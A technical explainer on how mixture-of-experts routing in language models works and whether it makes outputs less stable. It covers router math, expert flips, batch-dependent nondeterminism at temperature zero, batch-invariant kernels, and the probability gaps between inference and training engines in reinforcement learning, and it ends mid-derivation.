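# How mixture-of-experts routing affects the behavior of deployed language models

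## How a mixture-of-experts model processes a token

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, or sparse model, is a language model in which each token (a word or a piece of a word) passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks per layer. A dense model uses all its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on every token. Developers choose the sparse design because it lets a model have many parameters without the computation needed to use them all on every token. The design adds a step that dense models don't have. In every such layer, a small learned component called the router scores the sub-networks for each token and selects a few to run.

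It is less obvious whether this routing decision matters to users. It might make the same prompt produce different answers on different days, make refusals depend on a few sub-networks, or change which questions a model gets wrong. It might also have very little effect, because sparse and dense models learn to predict the same kinds of text and could make much the same mistakes despite processing it differently. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some detail about what happens inside the layer.

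### Tokens and layers

A language model computes with numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for its two models, whose weights anyone may download. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The serving software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

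Inside the model each token has a vector, a list of numbers (2,880 of them in the gpt-oss models), which a stack of transformer layers updates in turn. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers. Each layer does two things to the vector. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text. The feed-forward block then processes each token's vector by itself, with no access to its neighbours. In its textbook form that block is

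$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where the matrix $W_1$ spreads the vector out to a larger width, $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function, $W_2$ brings the vector back to its original width, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant offsets. The layer adds the result to the vector it started from, so the block supplies a correction and leaves the rest in place.

An MoE layer leaves attention unchanged. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) describes how a set of smaller feed-forward blocks, each with its own matrices, replaces the single one. These smaller blocks are called experts. Nobody assigns subjects to them, despite the name, so researchers have to measure what each one ends up handling.

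### The layer, step by step

*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the layer in the form that Alibaba's Qwen3 models use. Let $x$ be the token's vector as it enters the layer, and let $E_1, \dots, E_N$ be the experts.

1. The router computes one score per expert, $s = xW_r$, where $W_r$ is a learned matrix.
2. The layer selects the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. This is top-k routing.
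3. A softmax over the selected scores turns them into positive weights that sum to one: $g_i = \exp(s_i) / \sum_{j \in S} \exp(s_j)$ for each $i$ in $S$.
4. The output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts produce: $y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(x)$.

Experts outside $S$ do not run. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) points out that neither their outputs nor their scores enter $y$. The same paper describes a single linear map as the standard router in current open-weight models, so the router is much simpler than the experts it chooses between.

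Developers select and weight experts in different ways. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a small, fully open research model that takes the softmax over all 64 experts before selecting eight, so the eight weights sum to less than one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 896 routed experts per layer. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), it passes each score through a sigmoid (a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1), adds an expert-specific correction, selects the top 16 experts, and then computes their weights from the uncorrected sigmoid values. All these versions keep a hard cutoff between the lowest-ranked expert selected and the highest-ranked one excluded.

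The DeepSeek-V4 models are an exception. According to DeepSeek's report (2026), their first several layers pick experts using a fixed hash function of the token's identity, so in those layers the same token always goes to the same experts, whatever the surrounding text.

In each layer, gpt-oss-120b selects four of 128 experts, which gives about 10.7 million possible sets. It makes 36 of these selections per token, or 36,000 for a thousand-token answer.

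According to a table in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026), each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B is 768 units wide and eight run at a time, which together make a block 6,144 units wide. So for any one token, the layer amounts to a dense feed-forward block that the router has assembled from eight experts.

### What a near tie does

In this example, a layer has four experts and $k = 2$. Each expert outputs a single number instead of a vector, which keeps the arithmetic short.

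| Expert | Router score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.999 | −2.0 |
| 4 | −0.500 | 0.5 |

The layer selects experts 1 and 2. The softmax over 2.000 and 1.000 gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and the output is 0.731 × 1.0 + 0.269 × 3.0 = 1.538.

The router margin, the score gap between the last expert selected and the first one left out, is only 0.001. Suppose rounding lowers expert 2's score by 0.001 and raises expert 3's by the same amount. The layer now selects experts 1 and 3. The weights stay the same, but the output becomes 0.731 × 1.0 + 0.269 × (−2.0) = 0.193. This is an expert flip, a change in the set of selected experts for the same token in the same context.

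If all four experts run instead, with a softmax over all four scores, the layer uses every parameter it has, which makes it dense. Its output is 0.776 before the disturbance and 0.775 after it. An ordinary feed-forward block is also continuous, because it consists of matrix products and continuous functions. In both cases, the change in the output shrinks as the change in the input shrinks. Ma and colleagues identify the discontinuity that routing introduces as the key difference between sparse and dense models.

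The size of the jump follows from the equations. When two nearly tied experts $a$ and $b$ trade places,

$$\Delta y \approx g_a\,\bigl(E_b(x) - E_a(x)\bigr)$$

which in the example is 0.269 × (−5), or −1.345. The margin does not appear in the formula. A smaller margin makes a flip easier to trigger and leaves its size unchanged.

A flip between experts at the cutoff may not visibly change the output. The expert at the cutoff always has the smallest weight of those selected, so its weight can be at most $1/k$, which is a quarter in the gpt-oss models and an eighth in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The two experts may also produce similar outputs, and the vector carries forward everything that earlier layers put into it. However, a model makes so many selections per answer that some will be close, and a flip in an early layer changes the input to every later router. How often flips happen, and how often one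 changes a word, must be measured.

### Shared experts and load balancing

Many MoE layers also contain one or more shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. The layer's output becomes

$$y = \sum_{j} E^{\text{shared}}_j(x) + \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

with the first sum always present. The usual argument for them is that a part of the layer that sees everything can hold common knowledge, which the routed experts then need not duplicate. Their number means less than it seems to. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) shows that several shared experts without weights of their own are equivalent to a single wider one with the same total parameters. The Kimi K3 implementation in *GC-MoE K3* in fact merges the model's two into one block.

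DeepSeek uses shared experts, while Muennighoff and colleagues found them ineffective in their own experiments and left them out. A shared expert processes every token, like a small dense block running beside the routed experts. This matters for the stability of the output because the router cannot switch a shared expert on or off.

Without load balancing during training, the router tends to favour a few experts, because those that receive more tokens get more training, improve, and then receive even more tokens. A common balancing method adds the penalty $N \sum_i f_i P_i$, where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of token assignments that expert $i$ receives, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it. The penalty equals 1 when the load is even and grows as the load concentrates. Muennighoff and colleagues add a balancing penalty to the ordinary prediction loss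 with a weight of 0.01, small enough that predicting the next token remains the main objective.

DeepSeek's newer models rely mostly on another method, which adds a bias to each expert's score. Training raises the bias of an expert that receives too few tokens and lowers the bias of one that receives too many. The bias affects which experts the layer selects but not the weights given to their outputs, so whether a selection flips depends on the gap between biased scores. DeepSeek also adds a small penalty for extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

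Both methods balance the load on average, but a group of requests can still send one expert far more than an even share of the tokens. Some systems then skip that expert for the overflow tokens.

### Active and total parameters

A sparse model's total parameters are all the parameters it holds, and its active parameters are those it uses on one token. By OpenAI's figures, gpt-oss-120b has 116.83 billion total parameters, of which 114.71 billion are in the MoE blocks. Only 4 of 128 experts run for each token, so the MoE blocks use about 3.58 billion parameters per token. Attention adds 0.96 billion, and the final step that turns the vector into vocabulary probabilities adds roughly 0.58 billion. The sum is 5.12 billion, compared with a published active count of 5.13 billion.

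The active parameter count depends on convention. OpenAI leaves out the input embedding, the table that converts each token into its first vector. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 3.31 billion active parameters without the input embedding and 3.75 billion with it, for a model with 31.75 billion parameters in total. A 13% difference between two published active counts may therefore come only from the counting convention.

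The computation per token depends largely on the number of active parameters. *Tying the Loop* (2026) notes that all parameters must stay loaded even though few are in use at any moment, so the memory required depends on the total number.

Recent open-weight models are mostly very sparse. The table uses the developers' own figures, taken from the OpenAI and DeepSeek documents already named, Mistral (2026) for Mistral Large 4, Mistral's announcement for the smaller model, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) for a model in a South Korean government programme. Amazon (2026) announced its Ergo model on 1 December, and eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* reprints the company's parameter counts. The percentages are calculated from these figures.

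| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 5.0% |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% |
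| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 17.3% |

Most closed developers do not disclose their architecture, and Muennighoff and colleagues could describe GPT-4 only as "reportedly" a mixture of experts.

Researchers often work with smaller, less sparse models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Ma and colleagues used, activates about 11% of its parameters, and OLMoE activates about 19%. Results from these models may not apply to one that activates 3%.

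Having two sizes, total and active parameters, also makes it unclear which dense model is the fair comparison. In Muennighoff and colleagues' tests, OLMoE scored 54.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The best dense model in their comparison with a similar number of active parameters scored 48.5%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model closer to OLMoE in total parameters, scored 66.9%. Whether OLMoE does better or worse than a dense model therefore depends on which size is matched, although the training data also differed, so these scores do not isolate the effect of routing.

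### Four meanings of "err differently"

The claim that sparse models err differently from dense ones can mean four separate things, and evidence for one is of little use in judging the others.

The most obvious difference between the two models is their error rate. One gets 18% of questions wrong and the other gets 25%, which a benchmark score is enough to show.

Two models can also have nearly the same error rate but get different questions wrong. An experiment in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) incidentally shows this within a single model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 81.65% with its normal routing and 82.40% with a modified setting on the same 2,000 questions, a difference well within chance. The modified setting got 74 questions wrong that the normal one had got right, and 89 right that the normal one had got wrong, so 163 answers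 changed between correct and incorrect.

Error overlap measures how often two models fail on the same questions, compared with what their accuracies alone would produce. Here both settings failed on 278 questions, where independent errors would have given about 65. Some excess is normal between any two models, because some questions are hard for all models. To show that routing matters, a sparse model and a dense one would need less error overlap than two comparable dense models have.

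A mixture-of-experts model can give two different answers to the same prompt under the same settings. Its average score might not change, but a user who asks once can't know which of the answers they received. Changes in which experts the router selects are a likely cause, but dense models also vary between runs, so only the extra variation should be attributed to routing.

The last comparison is how much sparse and dense models degrade when something disturbs the model or its serving. Compressing the weights or switching to another inference engine (the software that runs a trained model) can hurt either kind. Other disturbances, such as changing the routing settings, are possible only in sparse models. In the same Qwen experiment, an extreme choice of these settings cut accuracy from 81.65% to 54.20%.

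## Why the same prompt gives different answers at temperature zero

Hosted language models often give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, even though that setting should produce the same text every time. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of the next token. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, the raw score used to compute its probability. In 2023, people were trying to explain why GPT-4's answers still varied.

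A blogger writing as 152334H hypothesized that GPT-4's answers varied because it was a mixture-of-experts model and OpenAI ran many users' requests together in a batch, so other people's requests could affect how the model routed yours. The *‘GPT-4’ directory* on the writer Gwern's website lists the post as "Non-Determinism in GPT-4 Is Caused by Sparse MoE".

The idea came from a remark in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, a paper about image models by Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023). They observed that sparse models with a limit on how many tokens each expert may take assign tokens to experts in groups. When a group contains tokens from several inputs, the tokens compete for places. The same batch then always gives the same results, but the output for one input can change depending on the other inputs in its batch. This claim is narrower than the blogger's title because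 it applies only to systems that enforce such a limit.

A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *A question on determinism* gave a rival explanation. It attributed the variation to GPU arithmetic, which introduces tiny differences in the token probabilities. These differences can swap the top two tokens when they are almost tied. This explanation does not involve experts, so it predicts that dense models should vary too, whereas they should be stable if routing is the cause.

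### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

In September 2025, the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab described an experiment on Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large sparse model from Alibaba, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The lab sent the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

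All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, just after Feynman's date of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Answers tend to diverge further after a split like this, because each later token depends on the ones before it. But this first split accounts for very little of the variety. The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so the group of 992 must have split many more times.

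The company then replaced some of the kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs for single operations such as matrix multiplication. The new kernels did their arithmetic in the same order regardless of how many requests were in the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

This result is evidence against the idea that users' tokens were competing for experts, at least in this model and serving setup. The new kernels changed the order of additions but not the routing rule. If other requests had been pushing tokens out of their experts, that would have continued, and the answers would have kept varying.

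The router could still have contributed to the original variation. A rounding difference might have changed a token's score directly, or it might have changed which experts ran, which then changed the score. The experiment compared finished texts, which can't show which of these happened.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most of the numbers inside a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000.

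Two valid ways of adding 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 give different results if each step is rounded to three significant digits. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4. Adding in pairs gives 1,000 for the first pair and 8 for the second, and their sum, 1,008, rounds to 1,010. The exact sum is 1,012.

Real hardware keeps more digits, but the same thing happens in the last few. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that sum to exactly zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

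A language model does a huge number of these sums, because every number a matrix multiplication produces is a sum of products, usually thousands of them. Attention also contains long sums, and so does normalization, which rescales each token's vector. Operations that handle one number at a time have no order to change, so the differences in results come from these three.

### How other people's requests change the order

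A GPU has many cores, and a kernel has to divide the work among them. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, illustrate this with a row of four numbers and two cores. If the row arrives alone, giving it to one core would leave the other idle, so the kernel splits it. One core computes $a+b$, the other computes $c+d$, and the kernel adds the two results. If four rows arrive together, each core can take whole rows and add them from left to right. The first row contains the same numbers as before, but its sum has changed from

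$$(a+b)+(c+d) \quad\text{to}\quad ((a+b)+c)+d$$

With the three-digit numbers above, that is a change from 1,010 to 1,000.

The same principle applies to matrix multiplication. For very small batches, the fastest kernels may also use different hardware instructions, which add numbers in a different order. The order changes more easily in attention, because its sums run over all the earlier tokens in the text. It can depend on how the engine splits a long prompt and how much of the text it has already processed and stored.

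A server that receives exactly the same set of requests again returns exactly the same answers. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time. According to the company, the operations that produce a model's next token don't add numbers in an order that depends on which core finishes first, contrary to a popular version of the floating-point explanation. But a user controls only one of the requests the server receives. Everyone else's traffic determines the batch size, which changes from moment to moment. Servers that run on CPUs or on TPUs, Google's AI chips, have the same problem.

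The difference in the last digits usually doesn't matter, because the top token scores well above the rest. When two tokens are nearly tied, though, it can change which one the model picks, and the outputs diverge from there.

### Dense models vary as well

That explanation doesn't require a router, and in tests dense models also give different outputs for the same prompt. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports 50 trials on the dense Qwen3-8B in SGLang, an open-source inference engine. The same prompt in batches of varying size gave three or four distinct outputs, depending on which attention software the engine used. In a harder test that mixed prompts of different lengths cut from one long text, a single prompt gave as many as 18 distinct outputs.

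In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined the token probabilities behind the generated text. They ran four dense models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, each on a single GPU, and placed each test question in batches with other exam questions. The probabilities changed by similar amounts in all four models. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 barely changed.

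Fu and colleagues conclude that some models' answers probably vary more than others' because the models differ in confidence and answer length. Near ties between candidate words, where the choice can flip, are rarer when a model is confident and more likely to occur somewhere in a long answer. A sparse model's answers might therefore vary more than a dense model's for reasons unrelated to its experts, which makes the two hard to compare.

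### Does routing add to the variation?

In a sparse model, rounding can also send a token to a different expert, which abruptly changes the layer's output. Routing therefore plausibly amplifies the effect of rounding, but there is little direct evidence on whether it makes the final text less stable.

The most direct attempt to test this is in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a self-published book by Verma (2026). Using vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, Verma ran one prompt at temperature zero in five settings: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies of itself, and among 128 mixed prompts. Verma then counted the distinct completions across the five settings.

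In the first sweep, the dense Qwen3-8B gave two distinct completions and the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B gave four, but this difference did not replicate when Verma repeated the sweep five times. The sparse model's answers in the first sweep also diverged sooner, at token 13 rather than token 58. Both results had seemed to favour the routing hypothesis.

| Model | Type | Distinct completions per repeated sweep |
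|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Sparse | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Sparse | 3.8 on average |

Within the Qwen family, the larger dense model varied as much as the sparse one, so these results give no reason to single out routing. Only gpt-oss-20b stands out, but it comes from a different developer, and Verma acknowledges that the models differ in size, family and the code path that serves them. Verma also did not record which experts the models selected. gpt-oss-20b may be more sensitive because of its router, or its most likely wordings for this particular prompt may just have been closer in probability than those of the other models.

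In the chapter on the sweeps, Verma concludes that the sparse models produced at least as many distinct completions as the dense ones, which is fair. A later summary in the book describes the sparse models as more variable, but the tie between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B doesn't support that. A convincing test would need a sparse and a dense model trained on the same data, hundreds of prompts instead of one, and a log of every routing decision.

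### Changed text and changed answers

Two answers can differ in wording and both be right. Verma measured this separately, using a different disturbance called prefix caching. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, the engine can store its work on that text and reuse it. This saves time, but it also changes how the engine does the arithmetic.

The test used five sets of 200 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems, and compared each model's answers with caching on and off. Verma's figures are averages over the five sets.

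| Model | Text changed | Net change in accuracy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | −0.1 points | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | +0.9 points | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 0.0 points | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Caching changed the text of a third to a half of the answers but hardly changed accuracy. The net changes in accuracy were all smaller than the ordinary variation from one set of questions to the next. About 6% to 11% of the altered answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

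These changes can still do harm. For Qwen3-8B, about 15 questions in 1,000 went from right to wrong, but average accuracy barely changed because about 14 went from wrong to right. A user who asks one of those 15 questions gets a wrong answer because of a setting they can't see. Maths problems are also a forgiving test, since many different explanations lead to the same number. The results might be worse for tasks where the exact wording matters, such as writing code.

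The differences are larger at the extremes. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Atıl and colleagues on hosted models, which found gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst task results available across repeated runs. That figure is the widest possible spread, so the average could still barely change.

Verma did not repeat the GSM8K comparison for changes in batch size, or for the sparse models in the batch sweeps, so the book does not show whether batching makes sparse models lose more correct answers than dense ones.

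### What identical answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy was batch invariance, which means that a request's numerical result does not depend on the size or contents of its batch. Engineers achieve this by fixing the order of every sum in advance. For attention, they fix the size of each piece of work instead of the number of pieces, so 1,000 stored tokens always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the GPU is.

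Deterministic kernels are slower because they can no longer adapt to the load. On the dense Qwen3-8B, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with vLLM's default settings. Its first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut that to 42. SGLang's developers built a deterministic mode on the same kernels. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34% with two of the three attention options. Its tests of 50 trials, which had produced up to 18 distinct outputs in normal mode, produced only one in deterministic mode. That release supported only dense models.

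Batch-invariant inference can slow large sparse models much more. Zhao and colleagues measured vLLM's batch-invariant mode on three large models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3, and found that it reduced throughput by up to 74%. On Qwen3-235B-A22B, a run of 300 requests with realistic lengths took 37 seconds by default and 124 seconds in batch-invariant mode. Most of the extra time went into matrix multiplication and attention.

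The paper's own system, CORUN, avoids most of this slowdown by holding the batch size constant. It processes each prompt alone, then generates all the answers in a batch padded with dummy entries to a fixed 256 places. The fast standard kernels then always run on a batch of the same size, so they add numbers in the same order. Throughput was 15% to 324% higher than in vLLM's batch-invariant mode. CORUN suits busy servers, because with only one active request nearly all the work goes into padding.

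In the CORUN experiments, Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts on each model, first alone and then together, and the outputs matched in every case. Comparing only the text would have been a weak test, because the answers were at most eight tokens long and the Feynman answers agreed for 102 tokens before diverging. But the probabilities of the chosen tokens also matched exactly, and a disturbance would normally change those long before it changed any word. Two different fixes have therefore stopped sparse models from varying with their batch without changing the routing rule.

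A setting labelled "deterministic" doesn't guarantee identical logits for every model and configuration. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared logits bit by bit in recent versions of vLLM and SGLang. On the dense Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's default mode matched in 177 of 296 comparisons where only the batch changed, and its batch-invariant mode matched in all 296. On Gemma3-4B, also dense, the batch-invariant mode matched in only 193 or 242, depending on the attention software. One cause was an attention kernel that changed its method according to the length of the longest text in the batch. Many of these mismatches would never change a word of the output.

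Qin and colleagues also built an engine and proved, under stated assumptions, that its results don't depend on the batch. The engine doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models. They note that extending the proof to them would require batch-independent routing, which some designs with expert limits don't have.

DeepSeek took the most ambitious approach, writing batch-invariant kernels for the whole of its V4 models. One attention kernel handles each text on a single core. A second spreads a text over several cores when some would otherwise sit idle, but adds the numbers in the same order, so the results are identical. For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek mostly stopped splitting sums between cores and made up the lost speed with other optimizations. DeepSeek describes the overall slowdown as minimal. This seems inconsistent with the slowdowns others have measured, although DeepSeek designed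 its kernels for its own models, while vLLM has to serve many.

### What remains of the GPT-4 hypothesis

152334H was right that batching lets other people's requests change a user's answer. They do so by changing the size of the batch. The claim that expert routing causes the variation has held up less well, because dense models vary under the same conditions, so a sparse architecture is not needed to explain what users saw.

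Routing could still make the variation larger than it would otherwise be. The gpt-oss-20b result fits this weaker claim and the Qwen results don't fit it particularly well, but neither is strong evidence. Counting expert flips directly would test the claim better than counting distinct texts.

If GPT-4 was a mixture of experts and OpenAI's servers limited how many tokens each expert could take, users' tokens may have competed for places as Puigcerver and colleagues described. Rounding would have made answers vary anyway, so we can't determine from the variation people noticed in 2023 whether tokens were also competing.

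## When two engines send the same token to different experts

Ma and colleagues counted expert flips directly by running the same text through two pieces of software, because developers usually use two for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model generates answers, and updates to its weights make the better-scoring ones more likely. A fast inference engine generates the answers, and separate training software computes the updates. Both hold the same weights, but their kernels do the arithmetic differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token. Batch invariance doesn't close this gap because it only fixes the order of sums within one engine.

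Ma and colleagues used the inference engine SGLang to run the sparse model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,048 mathematics problems, generating about 20 million tokens. They saved each token's probability and the experts that the routers selected, then ran the finished answers through Megatron, NVIDIA's training software. Megatron generated no new tokens, so both engines had the same context at every token.

### How far apart the engines were

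KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\mu(v)$ is the probability that the inference engine gives to token $v$, and $\pi(v)$ is the probability that the training software gives it, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_v \mu(v)\,\log\frac{\mu(v)}{\pi(v)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Ma and colleagues estimated it from the tokens the model generated, by averaging $r - 1 - \log r$ over them, where $r = \pi/\mu$ for each token. A token adds nothing if the engines agree on its probability, about 0.0012 if Megatron's probability is 5% higher, and 0.31 if it is twice as high. A few badly mismatched tokens can therefore raise the average a lot.

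The estimate was 1.535 × 10⁻³ for the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 2.4 times the 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the dense Qwen3-8B. If every token had the same gap, these averages would correspond to probability differences of about 5.5% and 3.6%. The real gaps vary, and the two models differ most in how often large gaps occur. Tokens whose two probabilities differed more than twofold were about ten times as common in the sparse model.

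Qwen3-8B is a separate model and differs in size, so this comparison can't establish that routing is responsible. To test that, Ma and colleagues examined the routers themselves.

### Which tokens flip

About 10% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's routing decisions differed between SGLang and Megatron. 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer, with an average of about six such differences per token. Two runs on one server that differ only in batch size might produce far fewer.

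The model has 48 layers. If each layer's routing decision flipped independently with a 10% chance, the share of tokens with no flips would be $0.9^{48}$, or 0.6%. The measured share was 6%, about ten times higher, so flips must cluster in certain tokens. Differences in flip rate between layers can't explain this, because if flips were independent and the average rate stayed the same, such differences would leave even fewer tokens with no flips.

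The router margin helps explain why some tokens are more exposed. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that a layer selects the same experts whenever the error in every expert's score is less than half the margin:

$$\max_i |\Delta s_i| < \frac{\gamma_k}{2}, \qquad \gamma_k = s_{(k)} - s_{(k+1)}$$

Here $s_{(k)}$ is the score of the last expert selected and $s_{(k+1)}$ is the score of the first one left out. Under this condition, $s_{(k)}$ can fall by less than half the gap between them and $s_{(k+1)}$ can rise by less than half, so they cannot change places. In the earlier example with four experts, the gap was 0.001 and the two scores each moved by 0.001, twice the safe limit.

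Even a larger error causes a flip only if it pushes the two scores towards each other. An error that raises both equally has no effect on the selection. Labzin and colleagues derived the condition to study how well routing in one layer predicts routing in the next, but it holds for errors from any source, including a change of engine. They point out that the same error can change one token's experts but not another's, depending on the margin.

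The clustering that Ma and colleagues found could arise because some tokens have small margins in several layers. It could also arise because a flip in an early layer changes the input to every later router, which makes further flips more likely. Their counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Tests with added noise

In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) deliberately added small random noise to the input of standard routers and found that the selected experts changed easily. Their alternative treats each router score as uncertain. It adds a learned correction and a learned amount of spread, draws several sets of scores, averages the resulting probabilities and then selects the top experts. They report that this made routing 38% more stable under noise in tests on sparse models from the Granite, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

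Random noise and rounding may differ in size and pattern, so we can't infer from the 38% how many flips between engines the method would prevent. In the same work, Li and Wicker also replaced strict top-k selection with mild random sampling. Accuracy rose slightly, and the model's confidence matched its accuracy better. The sampling deliberately changed which experts were selected, and up to a point these changes did no harm.

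Another way to reduce flips is to train a router whose choices have wider margins. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual linear router with a small multi-layer network. They report that it concentrates its probabilities on fewer experts, which should widen the margins. But ZAYA1-8B selects only one of 16 experts per layer, so a flip replaces everything the layer's experts contribute. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a flip usually replaces only the least important of the eight selected experts.

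### Why most flips barely matter

Almost every token in the Qwen experiment had a routing flip, but very few changed much in probability. In a separate measurement of the same model, Ma and colleagues found that probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for only 254 tokens per million.

Part of the reason is that many tokens are close to certain. If the model gives the next token a probability of 99.9%, a modest change to the vector will leave that probability near 100%. A flip also usually replaces only the expert with the smallest weight, and the new expert may produce a similar output.

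*Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the limiting case, in which two experts produce the same output for a token and receive the same weight. Swapping them doesn't change the model's probabilities, so comparing probabilities can't detect such a flip. KL divergence can therefore be small even when there are many flips.

Rare large gaps can still affect a long answer. Answers in the main experiment averaged nearly 10,000 tokens, so at 254 per million, an answer of average length would contain two or three tokens with a twofold gap. In a fresh run, any of these could result in a different word.

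### Forcing the engines to use the same experts

Ma and colleagues tested whether flips cause the extra gap by removing them. Their method, rollout routing replay, records the set of experts that the inference engine selects for each token in each layer. The training software then uses the recorded set instead of making its own selection. It still computes the experts' weights from its own scores:

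$$g_i = \frac{\exp(s_i^{\text{train}})}{\sum_{j \in S^{\text{infer}}} \exp(s_j^{\text{train}})} \quad \text{for } i \in S^{\text{infer}}$$

Keeping the training scores in the formula lets training continue to adjust the router.

In the four-expert example, a flip changed the layer's output from 1.538 to 0.193. With replay, the training software still runs experts 1 and 2 despite the changed scores. It weights them slightly differently, so the output is 1.537.

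On Qwen3-30B-A3B, replay cut the KL divergence from about 1.5 × 10⁻³ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, removing nearly nine tenths of the model's excess over the dense Qwen3-8B. This is much stronger evidence that routing causes the excess than the comparison with the dense model, because the model, the text and both engines stayed the same and only the choice of experts changed. The remaining divergence comes from rounding elsewhere, such as in attention, which also affects dense models.

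Ma and colleagues repeated the test on three other sparse models, after fine-tuning two of them. The table shows the KL divergence, in thousandths, and the number of tokens per million whose probabilities differed more than twofold.

| Model | KL without replay | KL with replay | Large gaps without replay | Large gaps with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.37 | 0.70 | 254 | 5.8 |
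| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4.06 | 1.17 | 2,250 | 216 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.03 | 0.50 | 98 | 1.1 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 0.37 | 0.19 | 17 | 0.7 |

Replay roughly halved the KL divergence in three of the models and reduced it by 71% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It also made large gaps between the engines 10 to 90 times rarer. Flips therefore seem to cause most of the large gaps, while ordinary rounding produces many of the small ones.

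Even without replay, Moonlight was more consistent than the dense Qwen3-8B, with a KL divergence of 0.37 thousandths compared with 0.64 thousandths. Routing still made Moonlight less consistent than it would otherwise have been. Shared experts, which every token uses, can't fully explain Moonlight's consistency, because DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has them and had the largest gap of the four models.

### Why flips can destabilize reinforcement learning

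A user might never notice a probability gap of a few per cent, but reinforcement learning can accumulate such gaps. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain how. The reward belongs to a whole answer, so an exact correction for the mismatch would use the ratio between the two engines' probabilities for that whole answer. This is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, and it varies too wildly to be useful. Common methods weight each token by its own ratio instead, which amounts to replacing the product with a sum:

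$$\prod_t (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

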